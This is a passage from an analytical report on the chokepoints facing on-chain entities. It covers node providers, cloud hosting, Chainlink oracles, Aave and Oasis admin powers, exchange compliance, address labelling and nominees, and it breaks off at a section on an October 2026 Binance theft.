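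Attackers can alter a website without taking over its domain, because most websites load code from outside suppliers. Basis Desk's *Judge Clears Peraire-Bueno Brothers in $25M Ethereum Wire Fraud Case* (2026), a daily news summary, reports that on 16 November 2026 attackers tampered with scripts from Optimizely, a company that helps businesses test their web pages. The scripts ran on 178 websites and replaced the wallet addresses shown there with the attackers' own. The attackers collected only about $7,040, but customers of an on-chain entity could lose much more if its payment page used such a script. A program that stores the correct contract address and never opens a web page avoids both kinds of attack.

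### What a hosted node does, and how it fails

Besides relaying transactions, a hosted node supplies information about the blockchain, such as an account's balance, a vote's result, or the likely fee for a payment. The provider can't forge a payment, but it can refuse a request, return an out-of-date balance, or record which account a user looked up and from which internet address. Consensys, the company behind Infura and the popular wallet MetaMask, confirmed in November 2022 that Infura collected such data from people who used MetaMask's default settings.

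Infura's failure on 11 November 2020 showed that many businesses relied on one provider. Its servers were running an old version of Ethereum's main software, with a bug that newer versions had fixed. When a transaction triggered the bug, Infura's nodes began to follow a different chain from most of the network. MetaMask displayed stale information for several hours, and Binance and other exchanges suspended withdrawals of ether and Ethereum tokens. Ethereum kept running for everyone with up-to-date software.

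A provider can also cut off users by mistake. On 3 March 2022, Infura blocked more places than it intended while adjusting its filters to new sanctions after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. MetaMask stopped working for people in Venezuela. They still had their keys and coins, and could restore access by entering another provider's address in the wallet's settings. Infura corrected the error the same day.

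The filtering of Tornado Cash five months later was deliberate, but just as easy to avoid. Infura and Alchemy refused requests that involved the sanctioned contracts, while smaller providers and private nodes still relayed them. Such a filter therefore mostly stops people who never change their settings. It would barely affect a program, which can automatically try a second provider when the first returns an error.

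Switching providers helps less if they all rent servers from the same company. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services in Virginia disrupted much of the internet for most of the day. Infura had trouble on several networks, MetaMask showed some users a balance of zero, and the exchange Coinbase went down. Ethereum continued to produce blocks, and MetaMask displayed the correct balances again once the servers recovered.

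### How concentrated the servers are

Node providers don't publish comparable figures for the requests they handle, so their market shares are hard to establish. MetaMask, which connects to Ethereum through Infura by default, reported about 30 million monthly users in early 2024.

Around Amazon's October 2025 outage, the tracking site Ethernodes found a little over a third of Ethereum's nodes on Amazon's servers. If Amazon hosted the same share of validators, a complete failure there could stop Ethereum from finalising blocks, which takes two thirds of the votes. New blocks would still appear and payments would still go through, but with less certainty. The share of nodes is only a rough guide to this risk, because one node can serve thousands of validators while another may serve none.

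A cloud company can also refuse blockchain customers. In November 2022 the German host Hetzner, whose terms ruled out crypto operations, cut off more than 1,000 Solana validators with about a fifth of the network's voting power. Solana kept running, and the operators moved to other hosts. An entity with only one server would have been offline until somebody set up another. This is more serious if the server also runs the software that makes the entity's decisions, such as an AI model.

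### The cost of running a node

An entity can avoid hosted providers by running its own node. Ethereum developers recommend 32 gigabytes of memory, a 4-terabyte solid-state drive, a four-core processor and a download speed of 50 megabits per second. Since July 2025, Ethereum's software has let nodes free 300 to 500 gigabytes by deleting old transaction history, so a 2-terabyte drive can still be enough.

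If the computer costs $1,000 and lasts four years, that is about $21 a month, plus about $3 for electricity if it draws 25 watts and power costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. At $1,500, which may be more realistic after this year's rise in memory prices, the total is about $35 a month. The internet connection is extra, but most homes and offices already have one. Renting a dedicated server of this size typically costs $50 to $150 a month. Hosted providers offer free plans that are more than enough for an entity that makes a few payments a day.

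The cost of running a private node is small for any entity with a treasury worth freezing, but maintaining the node is harder. A new node can take a day or more to download and check the chain, and it needs new software before each Ethereum upgrade or it stops following the network. The bug that disrupted Infura in 2020 would also have affected a private node running the same old version. A sensible entity would keep a hosted provider as a backup and compare its data with the private node's.

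A light client is a small program that checks a provider's answers against validators' signatures. It needs hardly any storage, so it costs less to run than a full node. It can detect a false balance, but the entity still needs at least one provider willing to relay its payments.

Nodes on other chains vary widely in hardware requirements and cost. A Bitcoin node needs less than a terabyte of storage for the full history, or a few gigabytes if it deletes old blocks after checking them. A Solana node that answers requests needs several hundred gigabytes of memory, more than a home computer has, and can cost hundreds of dollars a month to run. On a layer-2 network, an entity can use a private node to check its balance independently, but its payments still go to the sequencer unless it uses the slower route through Ethereum.

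### Programs and their customers

An entity that only holds and spends money doesn't need a website. Its software can store the address of each contract it uses, sign its own transactions and send them through any node that accepts them.

An entity that earns its income from the public is much more exposed. Suppose it collects $10,000 a month in fees for the use of a contract. If a takedown reduced use by 74%, the same percentage by which deposits to Tornado Cash fell after the sanctions, its monthly income would fall to $2,600. Its savings would be safe, but it might have to spend them while it rebuilt its audience under another name. An entity whose customers are mostly trading programs would probably lose far less, because those programs call its contract directly and may never have used its website.

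## Price oracles and the administrators of lending protocols

Some of the contracts an entity might use need a price from outside the blockchain. The main example is lending protocols, which are sets of contracts that let people borrow one token against a deposit of another. The contracts sell the deposit if its value falls too far. The operators who supply the price can interfere with such a loan, and so can the administrators who can pause or change the contracts. An entity that only keeps ether in its own account doesn't depend on either group.

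### How a price gets into a contract

A contract can't look up a price on an exchange's website, because every computer that runs the contract has to get the same result. Somebody must write the price onto the blockchain in a transaction. Some contracts calculate a price from trades on the blockchain instead, which needs no outside operator, but most large lending protocols use an oracle network. On Chainlink, the largest one, the price of ether goes through four steps:

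1. Data companies collect prices from many exchanges and combine them.
2. Independent businesses, the node operators, each fetch prices from several data companies. Each operator's software takes the median, or middle value, as Chainlink explains.
3. The operators sign their prices, and one of them sends the whole set to a contract called the aggregator, which stores the median.
4. A lending protocol reads that price through a second contract, the proxy, which points to the aggregator.

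One bad report makes little difference to a median. If five operators report $1,998, $1,999, $2,000, $2,001 and $5,000, the aggregator stores $2,000. It also requires a minimum number of reports, and keeps the old price if too few arrive. Chainlink gives the example of a feed that requires reports from 14 of its 21 operators, so eight of them could stop that feed from updating by not responding.

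The operators update the price only when the market price has moved by more than a set percentage (the deviation threshold) or a set time has passed (the heartbeat), according to Chainlink's *Decentralized Data Model*. PolicyLayer's *What is Oracle Feed?* gives 0.5% and one hour as typical values. These settings can differ between blockchains, so the price of the same asset may change at different times on each (*Signals and Spoils*, 2026). The settings can also change at short notice. On 27 April 2026, Chainlink announced lower thresholds for ether and eight other assets on Arbitrum, to take effect about two days later (*Lower Heartbeat and Deviation Thresholds on Select Arbitrum Data Feeds*, 2026).

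A multisig owns the proxy and the aggregator, and it can change the aggregator's settings or point the proxy to a different aggregator. After a switch, every contract that reads the proxy gets its price from the new aggregator. Chainlink lists extreme market events, token rebrandings and problems with data among the reasons for such changes. In September 2023 a change needed approval from four of the multisig's nine signers, and anyone can look up the current number on Ethereum. Chainlink also retires feeds, and it scheduled a batch of share and fund prices, including General Electric's, for removal in December 2025.

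### A loan against ether

Suppose the DAO from the earlier examples needs dollars but doesn't want to sell its ether. It deposits 10 ether in a lending protocol at a price of $2,000 and borrows 12,000 USDC. The protocol lets it borrow up to 75% of the deposit's value and sets a liquidation threshold of 80%. The loan's safety margin, or health factor, is

health factor = ether × price × threshold / debt = 10 × 2,000 × 0.80 / 12,000 = 1.33

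Once the health factor falls below 1, anyone can repay part of the debt and take some of the ether at a discount, without the DAO's signature. For this loan, that happens when ether drops below $1,500. At $1,490, a liquidator might repay half the debt, 6,000 USDC, and receive ether worth $6,300, which includes a 5% bonus. The DAO loses the $300 bonus and is left with 5.77 ether and a debt of 6,000 USDC.

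The contract makes this calculation with the oracle's price, whatever ether is really worth:

| Problem with the feed | Price in the contract | Market price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lags | $1,505 | $1,498 | The liquidation starts slightly late |
| It stops | $2,000 | $1,000 | No liquidation, although the ether no longer covers the debt |
| It is too low | $1,450 | $2,000 | A liquidator pays 6,000 USDC for ether worth about $8,690 |
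| It is too high | $3,000 | $2,000 | The DAO can borrow up to 22,500 USDC against ether worth $20,000 |

A stopped feed can help the borrower at the lenders' expense. With ether at $1,000, the DAO could abandon its deposit, worth $10,000, and keep the 12,000 USDC. Other people could buy ether for $1,000, deposit it at the old price of $2,000 and borrow $1,500 against it.

A more cautious protocol rejects prices that are too old. The DAO then can't withdraw any ether while it has a debt, because the contract has no current price to check whether the remaining ether would be enough to back the loan. It can usually still repay the loan, because repayment doesn't require a price, and then withdraw everything. If it doesn't have the USDC to repay, it has to wait for the feed to resume. If the price is then $1,400, liquidators may act before the DAO can add to its deposit. Outages on layer-2 networks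 create the same danger. Chainlink publishes a feed that shows whether a network's sequencer is running, so that protocols can give borrowers extra time after an outage.

An oracle is a poor tool for punishing one borrower. To liquidate the DAO while ether trades at $2,000, the operators would have to publish a price below $1,500. That price would reach every protocol that uses the feed, and thousands of other borrowers could lose ether too. The exception is a feed with hardly any other users, such as one for the entity's own little-known token. Chainlink could retire it without affecting many other people.

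### The LUNA feed that stopped

Venus, a lending protocol on BNB Chain, lost millions of dollars in May 2022 when its price feed for LUNA stopped while the coin was crashing. LUNA was the coin of the Terra blockchain, whose stablecoin, UST, was also collapsing. According to Venus, LUNA's price hit a floor in Chainlink's feed at about 09:20 UTC on 12 May, and Chainlink suspended the feed at $0.107. The market price kept falling to about $0.01.

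Anyone could now buy LUNA for a cent and borrow against it at nearly eleven cents. Two accounts deposited 230 million LUNA, worth about $2.3 million, which Venus's contracts valued at more than $24 million. They borrowed around $13.5 million of other assets. Venus's team noticed the gap about four hours after the feed stopped and paused the protocol almost two hours after that, at around 15:15.

The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022) put the loss at $11 million, probably after subtracting what the deposited LUNA was still worth. Venus later counted a shortfall of $14.2 million across three accounts, which it planned to cover from a $15 million risk fund. It also set the prices of LUNA and UST to zero, which temporarily stopped everyone with a position in those markets from using the protocol. Blizz Finance, a smaller lender on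 the Avalanche blockchain, had no risk fund. It lost about $8.3 million through the same price feed and closed, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt*.

Chainlink has since stopped using price floors on most feeds. Venus's contracts were also flawed, because they kept accepting a price that nobody was updating. In its documentation, Chainlink now tells developers to check the age of each price and to pause their applications or switch them to another mode if the price is too old.

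### Wrong prices in 2026

On 10 March 2026, a pricing error led Aave to liquidate 34 accounts that should have been safe. Their owners had deposited wstETH, a token that represents staked ether plus the rewards it has earned, so one wstETH is worth more than one ether. Aave caps the exchange rate between the two to protect lenders from manipulation. A program run by Chaos Labs, then Aave's risk manager, calculated updates to the cap (Live Bitcoin News, 2026). That day, a starting rate no longer matched its date. Aave's contracts valued wstETH at 1.1939 ether when the real rate was about 1.228, according to Coinlive.

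The error was less than 3%, but borrowers' safety margins were thin because Aave lets people borrow much more than usual against closely related assets. Rekt's *Aave* notes that the update took effect one block after the program submitted it, without human review. Liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH. The $26 million in the title of The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) is the size of the liquidated positions. The borrowers lost about 345 ether, or $700,000, which Chaos Labs promised they would get back.

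A fault at an outside oracle did similar damage in September. Pragma, which supplies prices on the layer-2 network Starknet, briefly sent wrong prices to the lending protocol Vesu. Vesu's contracts worked as designed and liquidated 47 loans with about $3 million of collateral (Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations*, 2026). The borrowers had done nothing to provoke this, and Vesu was still trying to recover their money the next day. An entity in their position would have had to rely on somebody choosing to compensate it.

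### Freezing a market and pausing it

Most lending protocols have an admin key for emergencies, usually a multisig. On Aave, the key's holders can freeze or pause the market for one asset. Freezing stops new deposits and new loans, but people can still repay, withdraw and liquidate. Pausing stops those too. Aave's freeze is therefore much milder than a stablecoin issuer's, which is closer to a pause, except that a pause applies to everyone in the market.

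If administrators paused the ether market in the loan example, the DAO couldn't repay its debt or get its ether back. Liquidators couldn't take the ether either, but interest would keep accruing and ether's price could fall. Liquidators might then take part of the DAO's deposit as soon as the pause ended.

Administrators differ widely in how fast they can act. Elem and Talmon report that Liqwid, another lending protocol, lets a single member of its core team halt transaction processing within 5 to 15 minutes if an oracle fails. The typical committee in their sample took 60 to 90 minutes to contain an incident. Some pause powers also expire. During the Balancer theft of November 2025, the exchange's team could pause the newer pools, but the time limit for pausing some older ones had run out, and the attacker drained them.

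### What Aave's administrators can do now

In November 2021, Aave's token holders first gave a group of elected community members the keys to pause the protocol's main version. Aave now divides emergency powers between two multisigs called guardians. A third multisig, the Risk Council, adjusts loan terms within fixed limits.

| Who | Signatures needed | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol Emergency Guardian | 4 of 7 | Freeze or pause markets |
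| Governance Emergency Guardian | 5 of 9 | Cancel a harmful proposal before it takes effect |
| Risk Council | 2 of 2 | Make small changes to loan terms and deposit limits |
| Token holders | A vote | Change any setting or upgrade the contracts |

The Protocol Emergency Guardian covers 19 networks. In the year before its latest change of members, most signers typically took 2 to 10 minutes to sign. Aave no longer publishes the names of new signers, to protect them from attackers. This also makes it harder for a court to give them orders, but Aave Labs, which develops the protocol, must know how to reach them because it regularly tests whether they can sign. In August 2026, Aave Labs' *Aave Governance Emergency Guardian* proposed replacing some of the other guardian's signers while keeping its threshold at five of nine.

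After the KelpDAO theft in April 2026, Aave needed to pause part of Umbrella, a pool of deposits that insures its lenders. The first guardian had no authority there, so token holders had to pass a full vote. *Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment* (2026), a proposal by LlamaRisk, a company that advises Aave on risk, would let the guardian pause and restart Umbrella. Software may take over some of this work. *Aave Risk Framework* (2026) proposes automatic freezes, and Aave expects to run some of its automatic safeguards on Chainlink's software. Chainlink's oracle network would then help determine when a market stops, as well as supplying its prices.

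Neither guardian can take a deposit or single out a borrower. The Risk Council could in theory push a loan into liquidation without changing the price, by lowering the liquidation threshold. According to LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management*, the council's two signers, Aave Labs and LlamaRisk, both have to agree. They can normally move a threshold by at most half a percentage point every 72 hours. With ether at $2,000, the threshold on the DAO's loan would have to fall from 80% to below 60% before the loan could be liquidated. At that pace it would take about four months, which would give the DAO time to repay the loan or add ether. The lower threshold would also affect everyone else who had borrowed against ether.

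Token holders can make larger changes. *DeFi Lending Reprices Risk as Liquidations Return* (Thompson, 2026) describes a proposal they were considering in September 2026 to revise how much people can borrow against ether and bitcoin. An entity with a loan has to keep track of such votes, since a new threshold can apply to its existing loans.

### The Oasis recovery

In February 2022, a thief stole about 120,000 ether from Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains, and the trading firm Jump Crypto replaced the money. In February 2023, the English court order against Oasis, mentioned earlier, led Oasis's administrators to take collateral worth over $200 million from the thief's loan.

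The thief used Oasis to borrow DAI, a stablecoin, from the lending protocol MakerDAO. Smith, in *Jump Executes Counter Exploit Against Wormhole Exploiter*, reconstructs the events from the blockchain. On 23 January 2023 the thief opened a loan position, called a vault, and deposited wstETH. Nine minutes later, they switched on an Oasis feature that would automatically sell collateral if its price fell. This gave one of Oasis's contracts permission to manage the vault. Oasis's multisig, which needed 4 of 12 signatures, could replace the code behind that permission.

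According to a statement by Oasis that Blockworks' *Jump Crypto Just Counter-Exploited the Wormhole Hacker for $140 Million* (2023) published, the High Court of England and Wales ordered it on 21 February to take all necessary steps to retrieve the assets. The recovery went ahead the same day:

1. Four of Oasis's signers added an outside address to the multisig.
2. The outsider set the waiting period for changes to zero and replaced several of Oasis's contracts.
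3. The new contracts moved the thief's collateral and debt to a vault that the multisig controlled.
4. The outsider restored the original contracts, and Oasis removed the address from its multisig after 1 hour and 53 minutes.

Somebody then repaid about $78 million of debt to release the collateral. Smith infers that this was Jump, which supplied the DAI, but Jump declined to comment. The net recovery was roughly $140 million.

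Oasis said it had been unaware that this was possible until a group of security researchers approached it on 16 February, five days before the order. It called the problem a "previously unknown vulnerability" in the multisig's access, according to White, who writes a newsletter critical of the crypto industry. Travers Smith similarly describes a flaw in the software. But BlockSec argues that the multisig's owners could, by design, carry out the main steps, which were cancelling the delay and replacing the contracts. BlockSec's reading is more convincing, since the outsider didn't need to break any of the contracts' rules. Oasis had kept this access "with the sole intention to protect user assets" from attacks, as quoted in Galaxy's *Top Stories of the Week*, but under the court order it was used for a different purpose.

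### Assets in contracts that other people can change

The thief was exposed by giving permission to one contract that somebody else could change, even though the thief never gave up the key to the vault and MakerDAO's contracts stayed the same. An entity takes the same risk if it keeps its ether in a lending protocol or lets an outside service manage its loan. A court with authority over the administrators can order them to use whatever access they have, or they may use it voluntarily.

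To judge this risk, an entity needs to read the contract's current code and find out who can replace it, how many signatures that takes, and whether a delay would give the entity time to leave. Oasis had a delay, but its administrators could set it to zero. The permissions an entity has given a service matter as much as its deposits, so a careful entity would cancel them as soon as it stopped using the service.

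Some tokens carry the same risk even in an entity's own wallet. StakeWise issues tokens that represent staked coins. Elem and Talmon describe how, after the Balancer theft, StakeWise's seven-member emergency multisig destroyed $20.7 million of these tokens in the thief's wallet and issued new ones to an address that StakeWise's DAO controlled. StakeWise's team then started a vote to give up this power.

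An entity can avoid administrators by using only contracts that nobody can change. It would be safe from an order like the one Oasis received, but nobody could pause the contracts during an attack. Depositors in Balancer's older pools lost their money because nobody could pause them.

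## Exchanges and suppliers: turning tokens into money, goods and services

An entity that keeps ether in its own account, and lets nobody else manage it, avoids issuers, security councils and lending administrators. But power companies, landlords, tax offices and most workers want ordinary money, so somebody has to sell the ether for dollars or euros, usually at an exchange, a business that trades crypto for its customers. If a supplier accepts tokens, as the hosting company did in the first example, the supplier usually does the selling.

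### Selling ether at an exchange

Suppose the DAO from the earlier examples has set up a company that wants to sell 10 ether for $20,000 to pay a programmer. To open an account at an exchange, the company sends its registration papers and identity documents for the people who own or run it. The exchange then gives the company a deposit address.

An exchange can't refuse an incoming transfer of ether, because anyone can send ether to any address, as Binance told ICIJ. But the exchange has the key to the deposit address, so once the ether arrives, the customer owns only an entry in the exchange's books. The exchange can lock that entry without doing anything on the blockchain, so it can stop the customer from withdrawing ether as easily as USDC.

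Software then checks the sending address against a list of labelled addresses and traces where the ether came from, often several transfers back. If another exchange sent the ether, that exchange has to pass on the sender's name and account details. If the company sent it from its own wallet, the receiving exchange may ask the company to prove that it controls the address, for example by signing a message with the wallet's key.

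If a deposit looks suspicious, the exchange can hold it and ask the customer for an explanation. In the United States, the exchange normally has 30 days to send a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office, and it is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. The report doesn't freeze the deposit. To seize the ether, police need a court order, which the exchange can carry out by sending the ether to a government address.

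American exchanges have some reason to hesitate before holding money on suspicion. The U.S. Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (2026) recommends a "hold law" that would protect them from liability if they voluntarily held suspicious assets during a short investigation. It also suggests consumer protections and transparency about freezes.

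### The rules and how many countries enforce them

The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Its "Travel Rule" requires exchanges to collect information about the sender and recipient and pass it on with a transfer (FATF, 2026). The American version applies to transfers of $3,000 or more. The EU's regulation on transfers of funds has no minimum and has applied to crypto since the end of 2024.

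| | FATF standard | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | Licence or registration | Registration with FinCEN, and usually state licences | Authorisation under MiCA |
| Sender's details | Full details from $1,000 or €1,000 | From $3,000 | For any amount |
| Customer's own wallet | Each country decides according to risk | No general duty to verify ownership | Exchange checks ownership above €1,000 |

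Many countries haven't put the standard into practice. Of the 149 jurisdictions assessed by April 2026, only one complied fully and 51 largely, while 64 complied partially and 33 not at all. In FATF's survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions said they had passed a Travel Rule, but 55 of those had not yet taken supervisory or enforcement action over it.

Offshore exchanges exploit these differences by registering in a country with weak supervision and serving customers elsewhere. Some tell customers to hide their location or give false information. Others pose as ordinary customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges, then trade there for their own clients. An on-chain entity could sell ether through such an exchange with fewer questions asked, but it would have to trust a poorly supervised company with its coins.

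These rules do not cover transfers between private wallets, because no regulated business takes part. An entity can therefore operate outside the rules by paying suppliers who accept tokens and spend them in turn. This works only until someone needs ordinary money, which may be many transfers later.

### How an address gets its label

Exchanges buy most of their labels from analytics firms such as Chainalysis and TRM Labs. A firm starts with addresses it can tie to somebody, perhaps because the police published them or an employee made a small payment to a service. Software then looks for other addresses that seem to have the same owner.

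The most common method for grouping Bitcoin addresses by owner is the multi-input heuristic. Suppose a payment of 1 bitcoin combines 0.6 from one address and 0.4 from another. Making the payment requires the keys to both addresses, so the software groups them as belonging to one owner. This grouping is wrong if strangers have pooled their coins in one transaction for privacy. The method also misses any address that its owner never spends from together with the others.

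Each Ethereum payment comes from a single account, so firms look for other patterns. For example, an exchange's deposit addresses usually forward their money to a few large wallets. ICIJ used this pattern to trace USDT payments to more than 35,000 deposit addresses at the large exchanges Binance and OKX.

Labels also go out of date. *SoK* (2025), a survey of compliance tools, says the databases need constant manual upkeep. TRM claims to have labels on over 3.1 billion addresses, according to a press release by Unit21, a compliance software company. People can't have checked more than a small fraction of them individually.

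### How often labels are wrong

Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, tested the method against addresses that European crypto companies had to report to the authorities. Among these addresses, the method never grouped addresses from different companies, and it found 71% of the pairs that belonged together, though one large company accounted for much of that success. The results were considerably worse for full clusters, which also include unreported addresses. Precision was 0.36, meaning roughly a third of what the clusters contained belonged to the right company. Recall was 0.44, meaning the method found less than half of what it should have.

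The true precision may be higher than 0.36, because an address that the software identified correctly would still count as an error if it was missing from the registry. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026), which uses a registry of this kind in Austria, found a few addresses that the companies probably controlled but hadn't reported.

Commercial firms combine the heuristic with other evidence and seem to label addresses more carefully. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis's labels with the records of three criminal services that police had seized. Chainalysis missed many addresses, with accuracy ranging from 24.54% to 94.85% across the services, but fewer than 0.5% of its labels were false positives. A US criminal court has accepted the company's evidence, although Thomson Reuters points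 out that the peer-reviewed test covered a tiny part of Chainalysis's data.

A low error rate for labels doesn't mean that most holds are justified. Exchanges also flag deposits that came from a labelled address several transfers earlier, and most of the customers they screen are honest. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 deposits are illicit, and the software catches 80 of them but also flags 2% of the honest ones:

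false alerts = 0.02 × 9,900 = 198

share of alerts that are false = 198 / (198 + 80) = 71%

These numbers are only an illustration, but *SoK* reports that vendors commonly find that many flagged transactions are legitimate. The U.S. Treasury says that the firms use proprietary methods with no common standard, and that confidence falls when money moves between blockchains. Some exchanges buy labels from more than one firm to check them.

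### Beacon and other alert networks

A label is useful to an exchange only if it arrives before the customer withdraws. TRM launched Beacon Network in 2025 to shorten the delay. TRM Labs' *What is Beacon Network?* describes the process:

1. An investigator flags an address.
2. Software follows the money as it moves.
3. If the money reaches a member, that member gets an alert.
4. The member can review the deposit and hold it before a withdrawal.

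The people who can flag addresses on Beacon, TRM Labs' platform for fighting crypto crime, include some police officers, TRM's partner companies and approved security researchers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TRM Launches Industry-Wide Platform to Fight Crypto Crimes*. TRM Labs says Beacon automatically extends each label to related wallets. By spring 2026, Beacon had more than 30 members, including Binance, Coinbase, Kraken and OKX.

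The network can send an alert about an address only after someone has linked it to a crime. After the Drift and KelpDAO thefts, TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) advised exchanges to screen their April deposits again 30 days later, because investigators were still attributing addresses. The second screening would be too late to stop a thief who had already withdrawn the funds.

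Members share wrong labels as quickly as correct ones. If an investigator mistakenly flagged the DAO's address, several exchanges could put its deposits on hold at the same time, and opening an account at another member might not help. Each member decides for itself, though, so one may release money that another would hold.

Investigators and companies also have to work together. The T3 unit, which helped Tether find addresses to freeze, closed without an announcement in late August 2026 after freezing more than $450 million. Slow responses and poor coordination had held it back, according to *테더·트론 T3 범죄단속반, 4억 5,000만 달러 동결하고도 8월 말 조용히 해체됐다* (채, 2026), a Korean report that cites Bloomberg. *TRM Labs Builds Rapid Response Layer for Stolen Crypto* (Jones, 2026) describes Beacon Concierge, a service TRM started in November to help police prepare evidence and send urgent freeze requests to the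 right companies.

*FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that after the Binance theft, the FBI published the thieves' addresses and asked the industry to block transactions "with or derived from" them. The "derived from" part is hard to apply because stolen ether may pass through many innocent people's hands, and an exchange has to decide how many transfers back to look.

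### How much illicit money gets through

The Belfer Center puts illicit crypto flows in 2025 at more than $154 billion, up 162% in a year. Such estimates depend on which addresses have been labeled as illicit at the time. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised its figure for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion as it identified more addresses. These totals cover all illicit movements on blockchains, so they don't show how much criminals sold at exchanges.

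ICIJ traced USDT from Huione, a Cambodian financial group that laundered money for scam gangs, to accounts at two large exchanges, Binance and OKX. Both exchanges had pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking financial crime laws and agreed to outside oversight. Binance accounts still received at least $408 million from Huione between July 2024 and July 2025. OKX accounts received at least $226 million after the company pleaded guilty in February 2025, including more than $161 million after the Treasury named Huione a money-laundering concern in May.

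Some of that money may have been legitimate, and a deposit doesn't prove that the customer could withdraw it. Binance didn't tell ICIJ whether it had frozen any. But former compliance workers at several exchanges said they had far more alerts than they could handle. One former OKX worker said staff had to deal with each alert within a few minutes.

The case of Carrissa Weber, a Canadian who lost more than $25,000 to a fake employer, shows how slow an exchange can be to freeze accounts. The scammers sent most of the money through wallets to two accounts at OKX. OKX had been monitoring those accounts closely since November 2024, months before the scam began, but froze them only in October 2025, after ICIJ had asked about them in August.

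Exchanges also struggle to judge money that has passed through a swapping service. In early 2025, five Binance deposit addresses received more than $900 million in ether from the swapping service THORChain within ten days, while North Korean thieves were using it to turn stolen ether into bitcoin. Nobody has shown that the thieves owned the Binance accounts, which probably belonged to traders on the other side of the swaps. John Griffin, a finance professor who studies blockchain data, told ICIJ that most exchanges treat money as clean once it leaves a swapping service.

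The United States supervises exchanges lightly. The IRS's small-business division oversees their money-laundering controls, but the agency's inspector general has found that the division struggles to do so. Under President Trump, regulators have also dropped several lawsuits against exchanges. Exchanges have strong legal powers to stop an entity, but they use those powers unevenly, and an entity can't easily predict which deposit will attract attention.

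### Suppliers who take stablecoins

A supplier can refuse a customer under its own terms of service, without a court order or a label marking the customer as suspicious. Hetzner relied on its terms to cut off the Solana validators it hosted.

Large cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services normally ask new customers for a payment card and a phone number. The bank that issued the card has already identified its holder, so the cloud company can partly rely on that check.

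Payment companies have made it easier for other sellers to accept tokens. Stripe opened USDC payments to American businesses in October 2024, and PayPal followed in July 2025 with payments from external crypto wallets. The seller receives dollars instead of tokens. The buyer may need only a wallet, but the payment company can screen its address. PayPal and Stripe were among Beacon's founding members, according to Ledger Insights' *Binance, Coinbase, PayPal part of TRM Labs’ new crypto crime response network*. A flagged address could therefore cause problems at an online checkout as well as at an exchange.

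A Visa or Mastercard that draws on a crypto balance lets its holder buy from many more sellers. The card's provider sells the crypto and the shop receives ordinary money, so the shop may not know that crypto was involved. But the provider has to identify the cardholder, much as an exchange identifies a customer.

Some online services don't require buyers to open an account. With x402, a payment standard that Coinbase introduced in May 2025, a server can charge a small stablecoin fee for a single request. This works better for buying data and computing than for paying rent or wages.

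Sellers have legal duties even if they don't ask customers any questions. The U.S. Treasury notes that US sanctions apply to technology companies and software developers as well as exchanges. An American hosting company therefore can't legally serve a sanctioned entity, even one that pays in ether. FATF finds that many countries let people trade crypto but forbid them to pay with it. In those countries, an entity may be able to sell its ether legally but not spend it at a shop.

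### Companies and nominees

An entity with no legal person behind it can't normally open an exchange account in its own name, because it can't sign an enforceable contract and has no identity documents. Exchanges that follow the FATF standard also look for the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls a customer. If a company has no such owner, they have to identify its senior manager instead. If a program has neither an owner nor a manager, the exchange has no one to identify.

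Regulators have a similar problem with services that run as smart contracts. In FATF's survey, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any such service covered by FATF's rules, and only two had licensed or registered one. A regulator that can't find a responsible person may be unable to act, but an exchange can still refuse the customer.

A wrapper company solves the access problem. Since 2021, Wyoming has let a DAO register as a limited liability company, even if software manages it, but the company needs a registered agent in the state. A Cayman Islands foundation company needs no members but has directors. These people can open accounts, sign contracts and receive court orders.

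Setting up a company for a DAO doesn't necessarily give a court control over the DAO's whole treasury. Suppose the company has $20,000 at an exchange and a smart contract holds the rest of the treasury in ether. A judge can order the exchange to hand over the $20,000. But the company's director may have no key to the contract and no power over the members' votes, so an order to surrender the ether might achieve nothing. The DAO would still lose its means of turning ether into ordinary money, and a director facing penalties might resign.

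It can also be hard to find out who owns a company. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies from reporting their owners to a federal database, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)*. Investigators may therefore have to get the names from an exchange or a bank.

Another way to get an exchange account is through a nominee, a person who opens it for somebody else. ICIJ obtained Binance's file on a woman with an address in a Chinese village, whose account moved more than $7 million within months. Another account, in the name of a 24-year-old from rural Myanmar, moved $2 million in nine months, more than a thousand times the country's average annual salary. A former prosecutor who reviewed the files thought criminals had opened the accounts in other people's names, or had made trafficking victims open them. In either case,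 the name the exchange had on file was probably not that of the person who controlled the money.

An on-chain entity could hire a nominee too, but the exchange follows the account holder's instructions, so a dishonest nominee could keep the money. As with a stablecoin freeze, the entity would struggle to sue, and anyone who sued on its behalf would have to explain the arrangement in court. The police would also question the nominee first, and the nominee may face prosecution for deceiving the exchange.

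## The Binance theft of October 2026 as a test of the freeze powers

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.4 billion from Binance, the largest exchange. Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026) reports that it was the largest crypto theft on record. Exchanges usually decide whether to freeze other people's money, but Binance had to ask other companies to stop the stolen money from moving. Stablecoin issuers, the lending protocol Aave and Arbitrum's security council all intervened. Most of these actions left a public timestamp, so outsiders can check how fast each power worked and how much money it reached.

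### The night of 29 October

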